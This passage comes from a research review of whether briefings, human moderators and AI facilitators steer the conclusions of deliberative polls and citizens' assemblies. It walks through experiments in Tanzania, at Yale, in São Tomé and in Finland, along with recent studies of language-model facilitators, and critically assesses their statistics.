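These results come from briefings that the organisers had tried to balance. In Tanzania, researchers, industry representatives, civil society leaders and politicians from all three major parties helped to write and approve the video. Material that gives reasons on both sides should not move the average much, since some people will go one way and some the other. The video's lack of effect therefore does not show that a slanted video would also have none.

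An organiser can get the answer she wants from an entirely true briefing by leaving out an option. Sandefur and colleagues asked about two ways of giving gas revenue to individuals, on a scale from −0.5 (against) to +0.5 (in favour). The citizens in their control group averaged −0.25 on cash payments and +0.23 on personal savings accounts. An organiser whose booklet offered only cash could report that people want the government to keep the money, and one whose booklet offered only the accounts could report the opposite.

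Experts often draw up the list of options. For a deliberative poll on democratic reform, Fishkin and his colleagues asked a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. This is a sensible way to balance left and right, but it would probably leave out reforms that interest voters and not political scientists.

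A briefing can also give the drawbacks of only one option. In one of the Tanzanian survey questions, people chose between selling all the gas at the highest price and offering some at a discount to help local industry, "even if this means that Tanzania receives less money". The question included that drawback of the discount but left out the drawback of selling everything at the highest price, which is that local firms would pay more for fuel. All the groups answered the same question, so this wording can't explain the gap between them. But a booklet with many such sentences would give readers reasons to worry about one policy and none to worry about the other.

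The effect of the order of arguments is harder to judge, because none of these experiments varied it within a booklet. In the pensions briefing that Barisione studied, readers already had a financial problem in mind when they reached the arguments about fairness. Farrar and colleagues varied which issue people discussed first. An organiser could cheaply run a similar test on a briefing by printing two versions of the booklet, handing them out at random and checking whether the readers' answers differ.

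An expert panel could include every party and still have nobody who would argue for a policy that most citizens support. Sandefur and colleagues also surveyed 124 people from government offices, universities, development banks and NGOs in Dar es Salaam. The opinions of this elite group differed significantly from the public's on five of eight questions, and on three the two groups leaned in opposite directions. The public favoured personal savings accounts, which the elite mildly opposed, and wanted international oversight of the gas revenue, which the elite did not. The disagreement over oversight is less surprising because some of the elite would have been the officials under oversight. The sample was small and self-selected, and the two main opposition parties did back a form of cash payment, so the panel in this study was probably broader than the survey implies.

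The elite survey included its own experiment, in which the researchers showed the citizens' results to about half of the respondents, picked at random. This changed elite opinion on three of the eight questions, and those who saw the results became less keen on saving the revenue. A poll's findings can thus serve as a briefing for the next group and pass on any bias that went into producing them.

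Members are there to learn, and an expert who changes their minds may simply know more than they do. The test for steering is whether an equally competent panel would have led the group to about the same conclusion. Organisers could check this by running two panels, but none of these experiments did, and none varied the content of the briefing. Everyone in Tanzania who saw a video saw the same one, everyone in New Haven had the same booklet, and all three of Minozzi's conditions used the same videos.

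A direct test would give some participants a balanced briefing and others a briefing slanted one way or the other, then put them all through the same event. The test would need to be large. With about 300 people watching only the video, the Tanzanian estimates had standard errors of roughly 0.07, so a slanted video that moved opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation would usually have gone undetected. An effect of that size could still decide a close vote. The test would also raise an ethical problem, because the organisers would knowingly give some participants unfair material, and nobody could present those participants' conclusions as the public's view.

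### An AI model as the expert

A language model could draft the booklet or answer members' questions during the event. Tessler and colleagues, who work on the Habermas Machine, note that its design deliberately set aside the quality of the information people bring to a discussion. They propose filling this gap with an AI "expert on tap". The model could draw on documents that organisers had vetted or search the web.

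Before the group meets, an AI model could teach each member about the proposals, test their assumptions and correct misinformation. It could also ask clarifying questions to help people who find it hard to put an opinion into words. During the discussion, members could attach notes to each other's factual claims, as users do on X's Community Notes, and the model could find sources. The group would then see only the notes that people with different views had found useful.

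In Tanzania and New Haven, people could question panels of experts, and those panels were in the part of each event that changed opinions. A language model that answers questions could therefore have more influence than a booklet with the same content. But it would also work with one person at a time, like the individual condition in Minozzi's study, where people learned facts at least as well as the discussion groups but reported changing their minds less. Neither comparison involved a language model, and a model that argues back differs from a questionnaire with videos.

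Tessler and colleagues see several risks in having an AI model supply facts to people who are deliberating. The model would have to be nearly as reliable as a human expert, pick the most relevant facts from a vast amount of material and present them neutrally. It could lead people to "predetermined conclusions" or drown out minority views in the name of accuracy. One-on-one coaching worries them in particular, because a model that builds a rapport with someone could manipulate that person more easily.

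Picking the relevant facts is the most serious of these for a briefing. A single answer can be slanted in all the ways a booklet can. A member who asks what could be done with the gas money will hear some options and not others, with some of their costs, in a particular order. Vetting the documents beforehand doesn't prevent this, because the model still chooses what to quote. If the model searches the web, the choice passes to the search engine and to whoever wrote the pages it ranks highly.

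People with opposing views can read an entire briefing booklet before the event. If 300 members each ask a model ten questions, however, none of the 3,000 answers will exist until the event has started. Reviewers can sample the answers afterwards, but by then members have voted. Reviewers could also ask the model likely questions in advance, which would catch a consistent slant but miss anything that emerges only in a long conversation.

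Members who get different answers from a model may have more to discuss, but this would address Blue and Dale's worry about a shared frame only if the answers differ in how they frame the issue. Three hundred conversations with one model could vary in every detail and still all treat the gas as a question of revenue. Omissions are also harder to notice in a conversation than in a printed list, because a member gets answers to what she asked and has no contents page to show her what she didn't ask about.

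Organisers could test much of this with the methods that Sandefur and Farrar used. Some tables would question a human panel, others a model with the same vetted documents, and others a second model or the same model with different instructions. If tables with different models reached different conclusions on the same question, the choice of model would be another design choice that affects the outcome, and the organisers would have to justify it.

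## Can a human moderator change what a group decides?

To give everyone a turn, a moderator needs the power to interrupt people, choose the next speaker and change the topic. She could use the same powers to favour her own opinion.

### Moderators who took sides at Yale

*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes the first experiment to randomly assign which way moderators leaned. In 2007, the 107 students in Vreeland's introductory politics course at Yale voted on their coursework, and the results were binding on the whole class. For writing, the options were three short papers, or one short paper and one eight-page paper. For exams, the options were a single final on the whole course, or a midterm and a final on only the later lectures.

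The researchers randomly split the students into 24 groups of four to six. Everyone stated their preferences in a confidential survey, discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exams. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

A graduate student moderated each group and was randomly assigned, in each discussion, to stay neutral or back one of the options. Moderators who took a side read three short scripted statements aloud, at the start, middle and end, and could also nod or shake their heads while students spoke. Those in favour of the long paper said, for instance, that ideas are the hardest part of an assignment and that this option needed only one idea, because students could use the short paper as a draft. Several of these moderators said the script made them feel paralysed.

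| Discussion | What the moderator did | Students | Voted for the popular option | Voted for the unpopular option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stayed neutral | 41 | 83% | 17% |
| Writing | Backed three short papers (popular) | 34 | 97% | 3% |
| Writing | Backed the long paper (unpopular) | 32 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Exams | Stayed neutral | 49 | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| Exams | Backed the midterm (popular) | 31 | 97% | 0% |
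| Exams | Backed the single final (unpopular) | 27 | 74.1% | 18.5% |

Moderators who backed the long paper raised its vote by 20.5 percentage points, and those who backed the three short papers raised the vote for that option by 14. On the choice of exams, support for the midterm fell by about 20 points in groups whose moderator argued against it. The single final gained 12 of those points, and the share of students who said they were indifferent rose by the rest. Moderators who backed the midterm raised support for it by only three points, which could easily be chance.

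We can learn little about moderators from that last result, because 94 percent of students in the neutral groups chose the midterm, so even the most persuasive moderator could add only six points. The 14-point gain for the three short papers was also limited, since it could not have exceeded 17. Some of that gain existed before anyone spoke. In the survey beforehand, 20 percent of students in the neutral groups wanted the long paper, compared with 12 percent in the groups whose moderators later argued against it. When Spada and Vreeland adjusted for these starting preferences, the gain shrank to seven points and was no longer statistically significant.

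The long-paper result is firmer. Support for the long paper rose from four students to 12 in the groups whose moderators backed it, and fell from eight to seven in the neutral groups. But the increase is still only eight votes in a handful of groups. As in the Finnish experiment, group members influence one another, and the researchers did not widen their margins of error to allow for this. They justified this by saying they had assigned students to groups at random, but random assignment doesn't stop members from influencing one another once they start talking.

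The 95 percent confidence interval for the 20.5-point shift runs from 0.07 to 41 points, so even slightly more uncertainty would make it include zero. The adjusted estimates are more robust. If group members' votes had a correlation of 0.3, the margins of error would grow by about 43 percent, but the effects towards both unpopular options would still be distinguishable from zero. So moderators who take a side probably win votes, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

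The experiment also does not show why the students' votes shifted. Each statement combined an endorsement with an argument, so students may have trusted the moderator's judgement or been persuaded by the argument. The researchers could have separated the two by having some moderators state a preference without reasons and others present the reasons without a preference. A laboratory experiment by Park (2012), which Spada and Vreeland cite, suggests that trust matters, because moderators with more expertise had more influence. Even if only the arguments persuaded students, the moderators still steered the vote. Students could dispute every reason they heard, but they would have voted differently under an equally competent neutral moderator.

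None of this changed the course requirements. The researchers had moderators argue for each option, and the three short papers won even among students whose moderators argued for the long one. But a shift of 20 points would reverse any two-way vote closer than 70 to 30, such as the 56 to 44 split among members in Ireland on whether to replace the abortion clause or repeal it.

Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators have more influence outside the classroom. Their students understood and cared about the options, which should have made them harder to persuade, and the moderators had no power over their grades. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada sat in on weekly meetings of the council that helps decide the city's budget and saw moderators interrupt and shout at participants. Some warned that people who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects. However, the undergraduates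 may have seen their graduate-student moderators as experts on coursework, and few moderators in a citizens' assembly have comparable standing on the topic.

### What does "a third of the variation" mean?

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) studied a much larger event, the national forum that the United Nations Development Programme organised in São Tomé and Príncipe to discuss the country's economic priorities. Public officials and figures from civil society were randomly assigned to lead the meetings, and some led several. The paper reports that leader effects were "extremely large" and, on many questions, accounted for more than a third of the variation in the meetings' conclusions.

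That share is a statistic called R-squared. Researchers average the conclusions of the meetings each leader ran, then calculate how much of the total variation between meetings comes from differences between those averages. Leaders' averages always differ somewhat by chance. If 35 leaders each ran a single meeting, each leader's average would equal her meeting's conclusion, and leaders would account for 100 percent of the variation even if none of them had influenced the discussion.

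Even if leaders have no effect, differences between *k* leaders are expected to account for (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variation in conclusions across *n* meetings. Once the overall average is fixed, the conclusions can vary in *n* − 1 independent ways. Differences between leaders take up *k* − 1 of these, and without a leader effect each way carries an equal share of the variation on average.

Humphreys and colleagues averaged the results by leader, with 30 to 40 leaders for each question. More than 3,500 people took part, so the number of meetings depends on how many attended each. The table shows how much chance would contribute with 35 leaders and 3,500 people. The last column applies the standard correction for chance to a share of one third, assuming the reported figure is uncorrected.

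| People per meeting | Meetings | Share expected from chance alone | Share left after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 233 | 15% | 22% |
| 25 | 140 | 24% | 12% |
| 35 | 100 | 34% | None |

The headline figure is therefore compatible with leaders mattering a good deal or hardly at all. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found the same weakness in earlier studies that used this kind of calculation to credit chief executives with large effects on their firms. They repeatedly shuffled the order in which leaders had served, recalculated the share each time and counted how often it exceeded the share in the real data. They found little evidence that chief executives affected their firms' performance, although sports coaches clearly affected their teams'.

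In São Tomé, the researchers used F-tests, which also compare the variation between leaders with what luck would produce, and allowed for differences between locations. At the 90 percent confidence level, the tests rejected the idea that leaders had no effect for nine of 12 questions, where luck alone would produce about one rejection. At the 95 percent level, they rejected it for seven, where luck would produce fewer than one. The 12 questions are not independent, since the same meetings answered all of them, but this is still strong evidence that leaders mattered. To guard against leaders swapping meetings, the researchers recorded any meeting run by someone other than an assigned leader under the name of a randomly chosen leader who should have been there and was not.

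Humphreys and colleagues argue that the share understates the leaders' power. In their model, a leader who dislikes the conclusion a group is heading for can overturn it with a certain probability, and the share can never exceed that probability. If the leaders and the groups are both evenly split between two options, the share equals the probability squared, so a share of one third would mean that leaders could overturn an unwelcome conclusion 58 percent of the time. But the model describes the true share, so the part of the estimate due to luck has to be subtracted first. If the true share were 12 percent, leaders could overturn an unwelcome conclusion about 34 percent of the time, which is still a lot of power for a discussion leader.

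The share can mislead in other ways. If every leader had pushed in the same direction, the share would be zero however much they had influenced the outcome, because there would be no differences between them to measure. If all the meetings had nearly agreed, leaders could explain a third of the variation while changing the results only slightly. Humphreys and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assess the total effect of having leaders. The study's web page has a note on interpreting the R-squared and a confidence interval around it.

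It is also unclear whether the leaders changed anyone's mind. They both ran the discussions and reported the conclusions, so a leader could have influenced the result while writing it down. In private surveys before and after the forum, average opinion shifted significantly only on taxes, where the preferred rate fell from 16 to 11 percent. However, the averages could also have stayed the same because leaders moved different groups in opposite directions. The researchers did not ask the leaders for their own opinions until a week after the meetings, by which time some might have adopted their group's view, though this seems unlikely to explain much.

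### Why did the Tanzanian moderators make no difference?

The Yale moderators stated a preference and those in the Tanzanian gas poll had instructions not to, so the lack of a moderator effect in Tanzania does not contradict the Yale result. Farrar and colleagues (2009), whose work Spada and Vreeland review, also studied moderators who did not state their views, and found no robust differences in policy opinions between groups with active and passive moderators.

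São Tomé fits this pattern only partly, because nobody recorded how openly the leaders took sides. Two other differences probably matter as much. A Tanzanian moderator could affect the result only by changing individual opinions, while a leader in São Tomé could influence the group's answer or how it was reported. The leaders in São Tomé were also prominent people with opinions about the country's economy, and participants may have found it awkward to contradict an official. The same would be true in Porto Alegre, where the moderators had something to gain from the outcome.

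To find out which difference matters most, researchers would have to vary these conditions within a single event. They could instruct half of the moderators to state their opinion, and have half of the groups agree on a joint text while the others vote by secret ballot. This would show whether a moderator's opinion affects a joint text more than it affects secret ballots. No one has run this experiment with the kind of trained moderators that deliberative polls use.

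### What do neutral moderators add?

Organisers could avoid moderator influence by leaving groups to talk by themselves, but in laboratory studies without moderators, people who discuss an issue often end up with a more extreme version of the opinion they started with. Strandberg and colleagues (2019) compared discussions among like-minded people with and without a trained facilitator who upheld rules of discussion, and found that opinions polarised less in the facilitated groups. Only those groups had a facilitator or rules, so either could be responsible.

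Spada and Vreeland offer a less flattering explanation for why deliberative polls don't polarise people. Many professional moderators have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy themselves, so they may favour agreement over disagreement without meaning to. A moderator can reduce polarisation by asking a like-minded group what an opponent would say, which gives its members a reason they might otherwise have missed. She can also reduce it by passing quickly over a strong objection to keep the mood pleasant, which suppresses an opinion. Someone who saw only the final survey could not tell which she had done.

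Spada and Vreeland report that neutral moderators made people more likely to see the procedure as fair in a study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak (2008). Fulwider (2005) randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without a moderator and found that opinions were more likely to change in the moderated groups. This could be good or bad, depending on whether people changed their minds because of better arguments or because of the moderator.

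A good moderator can also reduce inequality in who speaks. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found that women had substantially less voice than men in deliberating groups, unless the group contained many women or, where there were few, had to decide unanimously. Trénel (2009) found that better facilitation in online discussions could reduce such exclusion. But moderators don't always prevent it, as the complaints about dominant speakers at one European deliberative poll showed.

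The Yale researchers also tested a turn-taking rule in randomly chosen groups. Everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and each turn had a time limit. In the other groups, students could speak whenever they liked. The rule raised the vote for the long paper by about 17 points, whichever side the moderator was on. It had no significant effect in the exam discussion, where hardly anyone held the minority view at the start. This was only one classroom with the same small number of groups, but a formally neutral rule may have changed the writing vote nearly as much as a partisan moderator did.

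Whether the rule steered the students depends on which groups we treat as the standard. Students who wanted the long paper may have had good reasons that louder students talked over in the open discussions. If so, the open discussions distorted the result.

### Calling on people, summarising and closing a topic

A moderator who wants to influence a group seldom needs to state an opinion. The evidence is thinnest for her less visible methods, such as these:

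- **Calling on people.** She can invite a confident supporter of one option to speak first, so that everyone else responds to his account of the issue. She can also draw out quiet members on one side and leave the others silent. The Yale rule shows that the distribution of turns can matter, but the researchers randomised a rule that applied to everyone. They did not test a moderator who chose the speakers herself.
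- **Summarising.** She can describe a mixed discussion as broad agreement, so that anyone who objects has to contradict the whole table. In Tanzania, the researchers found no sign that moderators' summaries leaned towards their own opinions. Humphreys and colleagues suggest separating the leader's role in the discussion from her role in reporting it, which would show how much influence comes from each.
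- **Closing a topic.** She can move on after an argument she likes and before anyone has answered it, or let a favoured option take up most of the hour. None of these experiments tested this. Timekeeping gives her an innocent explanation every time, so an observer would have trouble noticing it in a single session.
- **Body language.** The Yale moderators nodded and shook their heads at students' remarks, but always alongside the scripted statements, so nobody knows whether the gestures had any effect.

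Participants may not be on guard against a moderator's influence. At Yale, some moderators were neutral in the first discussion and took a side in the second. They were told to deny having a preference on the second question if any student asked, but none asked.

Researchers could test most of these methods with scripts, as Spada and Vreeland did for stated opinions. For example, they could use a clock to give each option equal time in half of the groups and let the moderator divide the time in the rest. If the two sets of groups reached different conclusions, the timing would be the cause. They could test speaking order the same way, by drawing names from a hat. But a real moderator adapts to the group, pressing when it is undecided and holding back when someone looks suspicious, so experiments with fixed scripts could underestimate what a skilled and determined moderator can do.

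## Do AI facilitators steer live discussions?

An AI facilitator is a language model that guides, questions or summarises a live discussion. Unlike human moderators, who can each lead only one table at a time and have their own styles, it can run at every table at once with the same instructions. Organisers could therefore give every group a facilitator at little cost, but any bias in the model would push all the groups in the same direction.

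### Dividing $7,200 between nine charities

The most direct evidence comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025 this Google DeepMind team recruited people online and put them in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200. The experiment consisted of two studies, which 879 participants completed. Each group considered nine charities, three in each of three rounds. In each round, the members privately split a budget between the three charities, discussed it by text chat for five minutes and then privately split it again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final splits. The researchers told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the real donations, so everyone had a reason to converge.

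Study 1, with 204 people, compared three fast models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini) given only a brief instruction to help the group reach consensus. Study 2, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with a summarising facilitator and one with a "principles" facilitator. The principles facilitator looked for problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and then usually asked a question. Both kinds of facilitator were instructed to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas.

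Parisi and colleagues scored each group's agreement from 0 to 100, using a rescaled version of Krippendorff's alpha. With three people and three charities, their formula simplifies to the share of the variation in the group's nine numbers that comes from differences between charities rather than between people. If the members choose 50/30/20, 40/40/20 and 50/25/25, the squared distances of the nine numbers from their overall average add up to 1,150, and those from each charity's own average add up to 200. The score is 100 × (1 − 200/1,150), or about 83. Three identical splits would score 100.

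The score can be misleading when a group favours a nearly equal split. Members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score zero, even though they are never more than a point apart on any option, because all the variation comes from differences between people. The researchers also measured the distance between members' splits directly and again found only small differences between the conditions, so this probably did not affect the main result.

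The table gives the averages per round in Study 2.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Principles facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in who spoke (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
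| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator significantly changed how much agreement the discussion produced. The paper calls the effects on consensus consistently positive, but agreement rose by 29 points without a facilitator and by only 26 with the principles facilitator. Facilitators had little room to increase agreement, because groups started at around 50 and, in at least half of the rounds without a facilitator, reached the maximum of 100. Everyone had the same information and an incentive to agree, which would not be true in an assembly on abortion or immigration.

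### One charity lost money

Facilitators can change what groups decide without changing how much they agree. The Global Fund for Women, which funds women-led organisations, received 5.5 percentage points less of its round's budget with the principles facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. The larger cut is about a sixth of a charity's average share of a round, which is 33 percent. If all the groups had used the principles facilitator instead of none, the charity would have received very roughly $115 less of the $6,281 distributed in Study 2.

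The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for both cuts, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The researchers designed the study to measure consensus, and they describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory and not separately powered. Nine charities and two styles make 18 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual 5 percent threshold, although a p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after correcting for that.

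A bigger problem is that each group discussed the Global Fund for Women only once, so each condition rests on about 75 groups. Members of a group usually finished with similar splits, so 75 groups of three are closer to 75 observations than to 225. If the test counted every person separately, a p-value of 0.001 could rise to about 0.06. The charity received less under both facilitation styles than in unfacilitated groups, which makes the effect more believable. But both comparisons used the same unfacilitated groups, so if those groups happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both styles would appear to reduce its funding.

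Groups that Gemini facilitated in Study 1 gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator. Every group in Study 1 had a facilitator, so the comparison must use people from outside that study.

It is also unclear whether the cut, if real, would be a distortion. The same problem came up with the turn-taking rule at Yale, where the answer depended on which groups were used as the standard. If the facilitator's questions led people to think harder about where money would do the most good, the facilitated decision might be the better one. A comparison with skilled human facilitators would help, but the study didn't include one because few people would pay a professional to run a five-minute chat.

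### How a summary could anchor a group

Parisi and colleagues propose that facilitators steered groups by repeating participants' suggestions. When a model restates an unusual proposed number, that number becomes more prominent and sounds more official, and the group may start to bargain around it.

In an invented example, three people are deciding how much to give a women's charity. Ana suggests 30 percent, Ben 35 and Carl 5. Carl's number might have scrolled out of sight, but the facilitator writes that proposals range from 5 to 35 percent and asks whether there is a midpoint. The group settles on 20. The facilitator said nothing false and suggested no number of its own, but Carl's one remark lowered the result and Ana's had no effect on it, because the midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest proposals.

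The real transcripts are less clear-cut. In one Study 1 round, one member proposed a 40/40/20 split between two animal charities and a housing charity for orphans, and another proposed 50/50/0. Gemini restated both, then offered the more extreme split, 50/50/0, as a possible agreement and repeated it until all three members had accepted. But the first member had already volunteered to move to it, the third also preferred animals, and Gemini had twice invited someone to argue for the orphans. Gemini may only have been summarizing an agreement that was forming anyway.

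A round with GPT-5 mini is more worrying. The model posted three ways to split the money before anyone had expressed a view, so it set the group's options. One member wanted 20 percent for the rainforest charity and 40 for each of the others, but later typed "option c", which gave the rainforest 40. The member then wrote that the rainforest should get 20, but the model still used 40 in its final average, which moved about seven points from aid for Sudan to the rainforest. Time ran out before anyone replied, so the error may not have affected the decision, but a tired group could easily have accepted the figure.

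The proposed mechanism does not explain the main result well. The larger cut came with the principles facilitator, which mostly asked whether an apparent agreement was real or invited people to respond to each other. Being asked for reasons may hurt a charity that people like but find hard to defend. This is a guess based on one remark, from a member of a group without a facilitator who called the women's charity "too vague".

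The researchers also note that facilitators shifted allocations most for the charities people disagreed about most. This fits the anchoring explanation, since outlying proposals occur only when people disagree, but charities with more varied allocations will also show bigger differences by chance. A cleaner test would give some groups summaries that repeat the proposed numbers and others summaries that leave them out.

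### Who spoke, and what participants thought

Participants in Study 2 chose their favourite round at the end, and the paper reports a clear, statistically significant preference for having a facilitator. Those who preferred the summarising facilitator most often mentioned structure and recaps, while those who preferred the principles facilitator praised its questions. Both groups often said their facilitator had included everyone. People who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer the round without a facilitator.

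The size of the preference is harder to judge. Two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so people choosing at random would pick a facilitated round two thirds of the time. People who preferred no facilitator made 239 comments about how much the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, at least 35 percent of participants liked the unfacilitated round best, about the one third expected by chance.

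The facilitators also did not make participation more equal. People sent about one fewer message per round when a facilitator was present, and the messages were spread among the three members about as unevenly as without one. In Study 1, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per round, while the three human participants together wrote 116. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote much less and its groups talked slightly more, yet participants liked it least.

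Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but in the ratings after each round, participants did not report feeling more heard with a facilitator than without one. Only the comments from people explaining why they preferred AI mention feeling included. They also write that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where steering occurred, but the paper lists no survey question about trust. The safer conclusion is that people can like a facilitator that does not spread the talking more evenly.

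### Automated moderation in Finland

A Finnish experiment did include human moderators. Grönlund and Herne's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes a Citizens' Parliament of 671 people that followed the format of a deliberative poll. Organisers drew participants from a random sample of 30,000 Finns and randomly assigned them to meet in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on an online platform with automated moderation. Groups of about ten discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes. All three settings used the same briefing and let people question experts.

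Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Support grew for legalising cannabis and for a trial of permitted drug use, and fell for easing the fuel tax and lifting the duty on diesel, according to Lovio's article *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*. The article comes from Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund, which helped organise the event. Participants also learned about the issues in every setting. Grönlund and Herne found slight differences in how far opinions moved, but conclude that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall. Automated moderation was considerably cheaper.

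We can infer little from this result about models like the ones in the charity study. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for deliberative polls that queues speakers, manages the agenda and nudges participants. Fishkin worked on both that platform and the Finnish experiment, so the experiment may have used it or something similar. A system that only manages turns and topics doesn't write summaries, so it can't repeat an outlier in one. It can still influence a group through timing and speaking order, but it has far fewer ways to do so than a model that writes.

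The Finnish study was also better at detecting large differences between settings than at ruling out small ones, because 671 people in groups of ten make only about 67 groups, or 22 per setting. An earlier abstract by Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues, *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, reports that the researchers expected no difference between the settings and expected opinions to become more progressive. The results matched both expectations. But all the groups shared a briefing and had access to experts, so if these leaned in one direction, opinions would have moved that way in every setting. The comparison can show that the automated moderator added little steering of its own, at least on these topics, but it cannot show that the event as a whole was neutral.

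Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe another Finnish experiment in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* About 400 students deliberated on AI in higher education in spring 2026. The researchers varied whether AI helped the students learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their viewpoints, so the experiment could separate the effects of these two uses.

### AI-guided reflection before the discussion

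Organisers could avoid some of the risks of live facilitation by using AI only before the discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues tested this approach in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026) with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by police.

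Participants first read a neutral introduction and gave their opinion. Some then spent seven minutes chatting with an AI model that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. All participants then joined a text discussion without AI.

Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the AI chat than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after solitary writing. About 62 percent of the AI groups scored above the median control group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members started on opposite sides. Solitary writing had no detectable effect on quality.

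Gemma 4 produced these scores by rating each message on criteria such as how well it justified claims and how it treated counterarguments. The same model was also the reflection partner, so participants who had just spent seven minutes with it may have picked up ways of arguing that it rates highly. Li and colleagues checked its ratings against a different Google model and had people check 108 messages, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

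The AI chat had no visible effect on final opinions. On a seven-point scale, people moved by an average of 0.73 points after the AI chat, 0.76 after writing alone and 0.79 after the video, and the direction did not differ. The AI chat only made some of the change happen earlier. During the reflection stage, 30 percent of the people who talked to the AI changed their answer, compared with 17 percent of those who watched the video. This fits Goodin and Niemeyer's idea of "deliberation within", although the control group caught up once discussion began.

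The size of the shifts alone would be poor evidence against steering, since two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. The finding on direction is more reassuring, but Li and colleagues wrote the model's instructions to make it neutral, and they warn that ordinary chatbots, which are designed to answer questions, might behave differently. After the chat, participants reported slightly more empathy for opponents, and a slightly better understanding of their reasons, than those who had reflected alone. Most of these gains were no longer distinguishable after the discussion.

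### An AI that speaks for the minority

An AI facilitator could also help people who are afraid to disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this with 96 Koreans in 24 groups of four (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026). Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. The groups then chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire.

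Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the model posted counterarguments to the majority's view. In the other half, the junior member could also send the model private messages. The model paraphrased these and posted them as its own, mixed in with its own objections. Only the junior member knew about this channel.

Juniors rated their satisfaction with the decision-making process at 4.9 out of 7 when the AI argued by itself, compared with 3.8 without AI. The private channel, designed to protect them, lowered that rating to 2.9. It also lowered their rating of how safe they felt disagreeing from 4.3 to 3.2. They typed somewhat more, but the seniors didn't take the messages seriously. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior whose argument was dismissed this way could not defend it as her own.

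The decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. In a shorter paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) give this figure for all the conditions and conclude that neither kind of AI was enough to change the outcome. With only 12 decisions for each kind, the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. Three people would also outvote one under majority rule, so the figure does not show that the seniors silenced anyone. But the juniors' ratings changed a good deal while the seniors kept getting their way, which is one reason satisfaction is a poor check on undue influence.

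These seniors dismissed the AI, but the groups in the charity study seem to have accepted its summaries. One explanation is that the charity facilitators repeated proposals that participants had made openly, often naming the person, while the Korean model presented the junior's opinion as its own. People may give more weight to a summary of a colleague's view than to an AI's opinion. If so, AI facilitators have more influence when they appear only to report participants' views. No one has tested this directly.

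### AI agents as members of the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026), AI agents took part as ordinary group members in a task unrelated to policy. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, saw each other's description and learned how similar the two were. The researchers then measured how far the whole group had converged on one way of describing it.

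When agents made up 12.5 percent of the group, it converged 8 percent more strongly than a group of humans alone. Convergence was 23 percent weaker when agents were a third of the group and 14.5 percent weaker when they were half. It recovered when they were three quarters, but the group adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. Groups led by humans described it as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares. Agents supplied 61 percent of the final vocabulary even when they were only a third of the group.

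Chen and colleagues attribute this influence to the agents' similar starting descriptions and their tendency to keep them. Copies of one model begin with nearly the same description, so they act like a bloc without being coordinated. People at first resisted copying partners they took to be AI, but began to copy them as the agents' wording became the group's norm. When the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, the group converged less, but the agents influenced its ideas more.

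The rise and fall with the share of agents needs replication, because the group with 12.5 percent agents had only three, which implies 24 members and very few independent observations. People probably also care less about how to describe a shape than about drug policy, so they may give up their wording more easily.

Study 2 of the charity experiment used the same Gemini model in every facilitated group. If an assembly also used one model at every table, that model could tilt all the tables in the same direction. Comparing the tables with each other would not reveal that shared lean, so organisers would need some tables with a different model and others with none.

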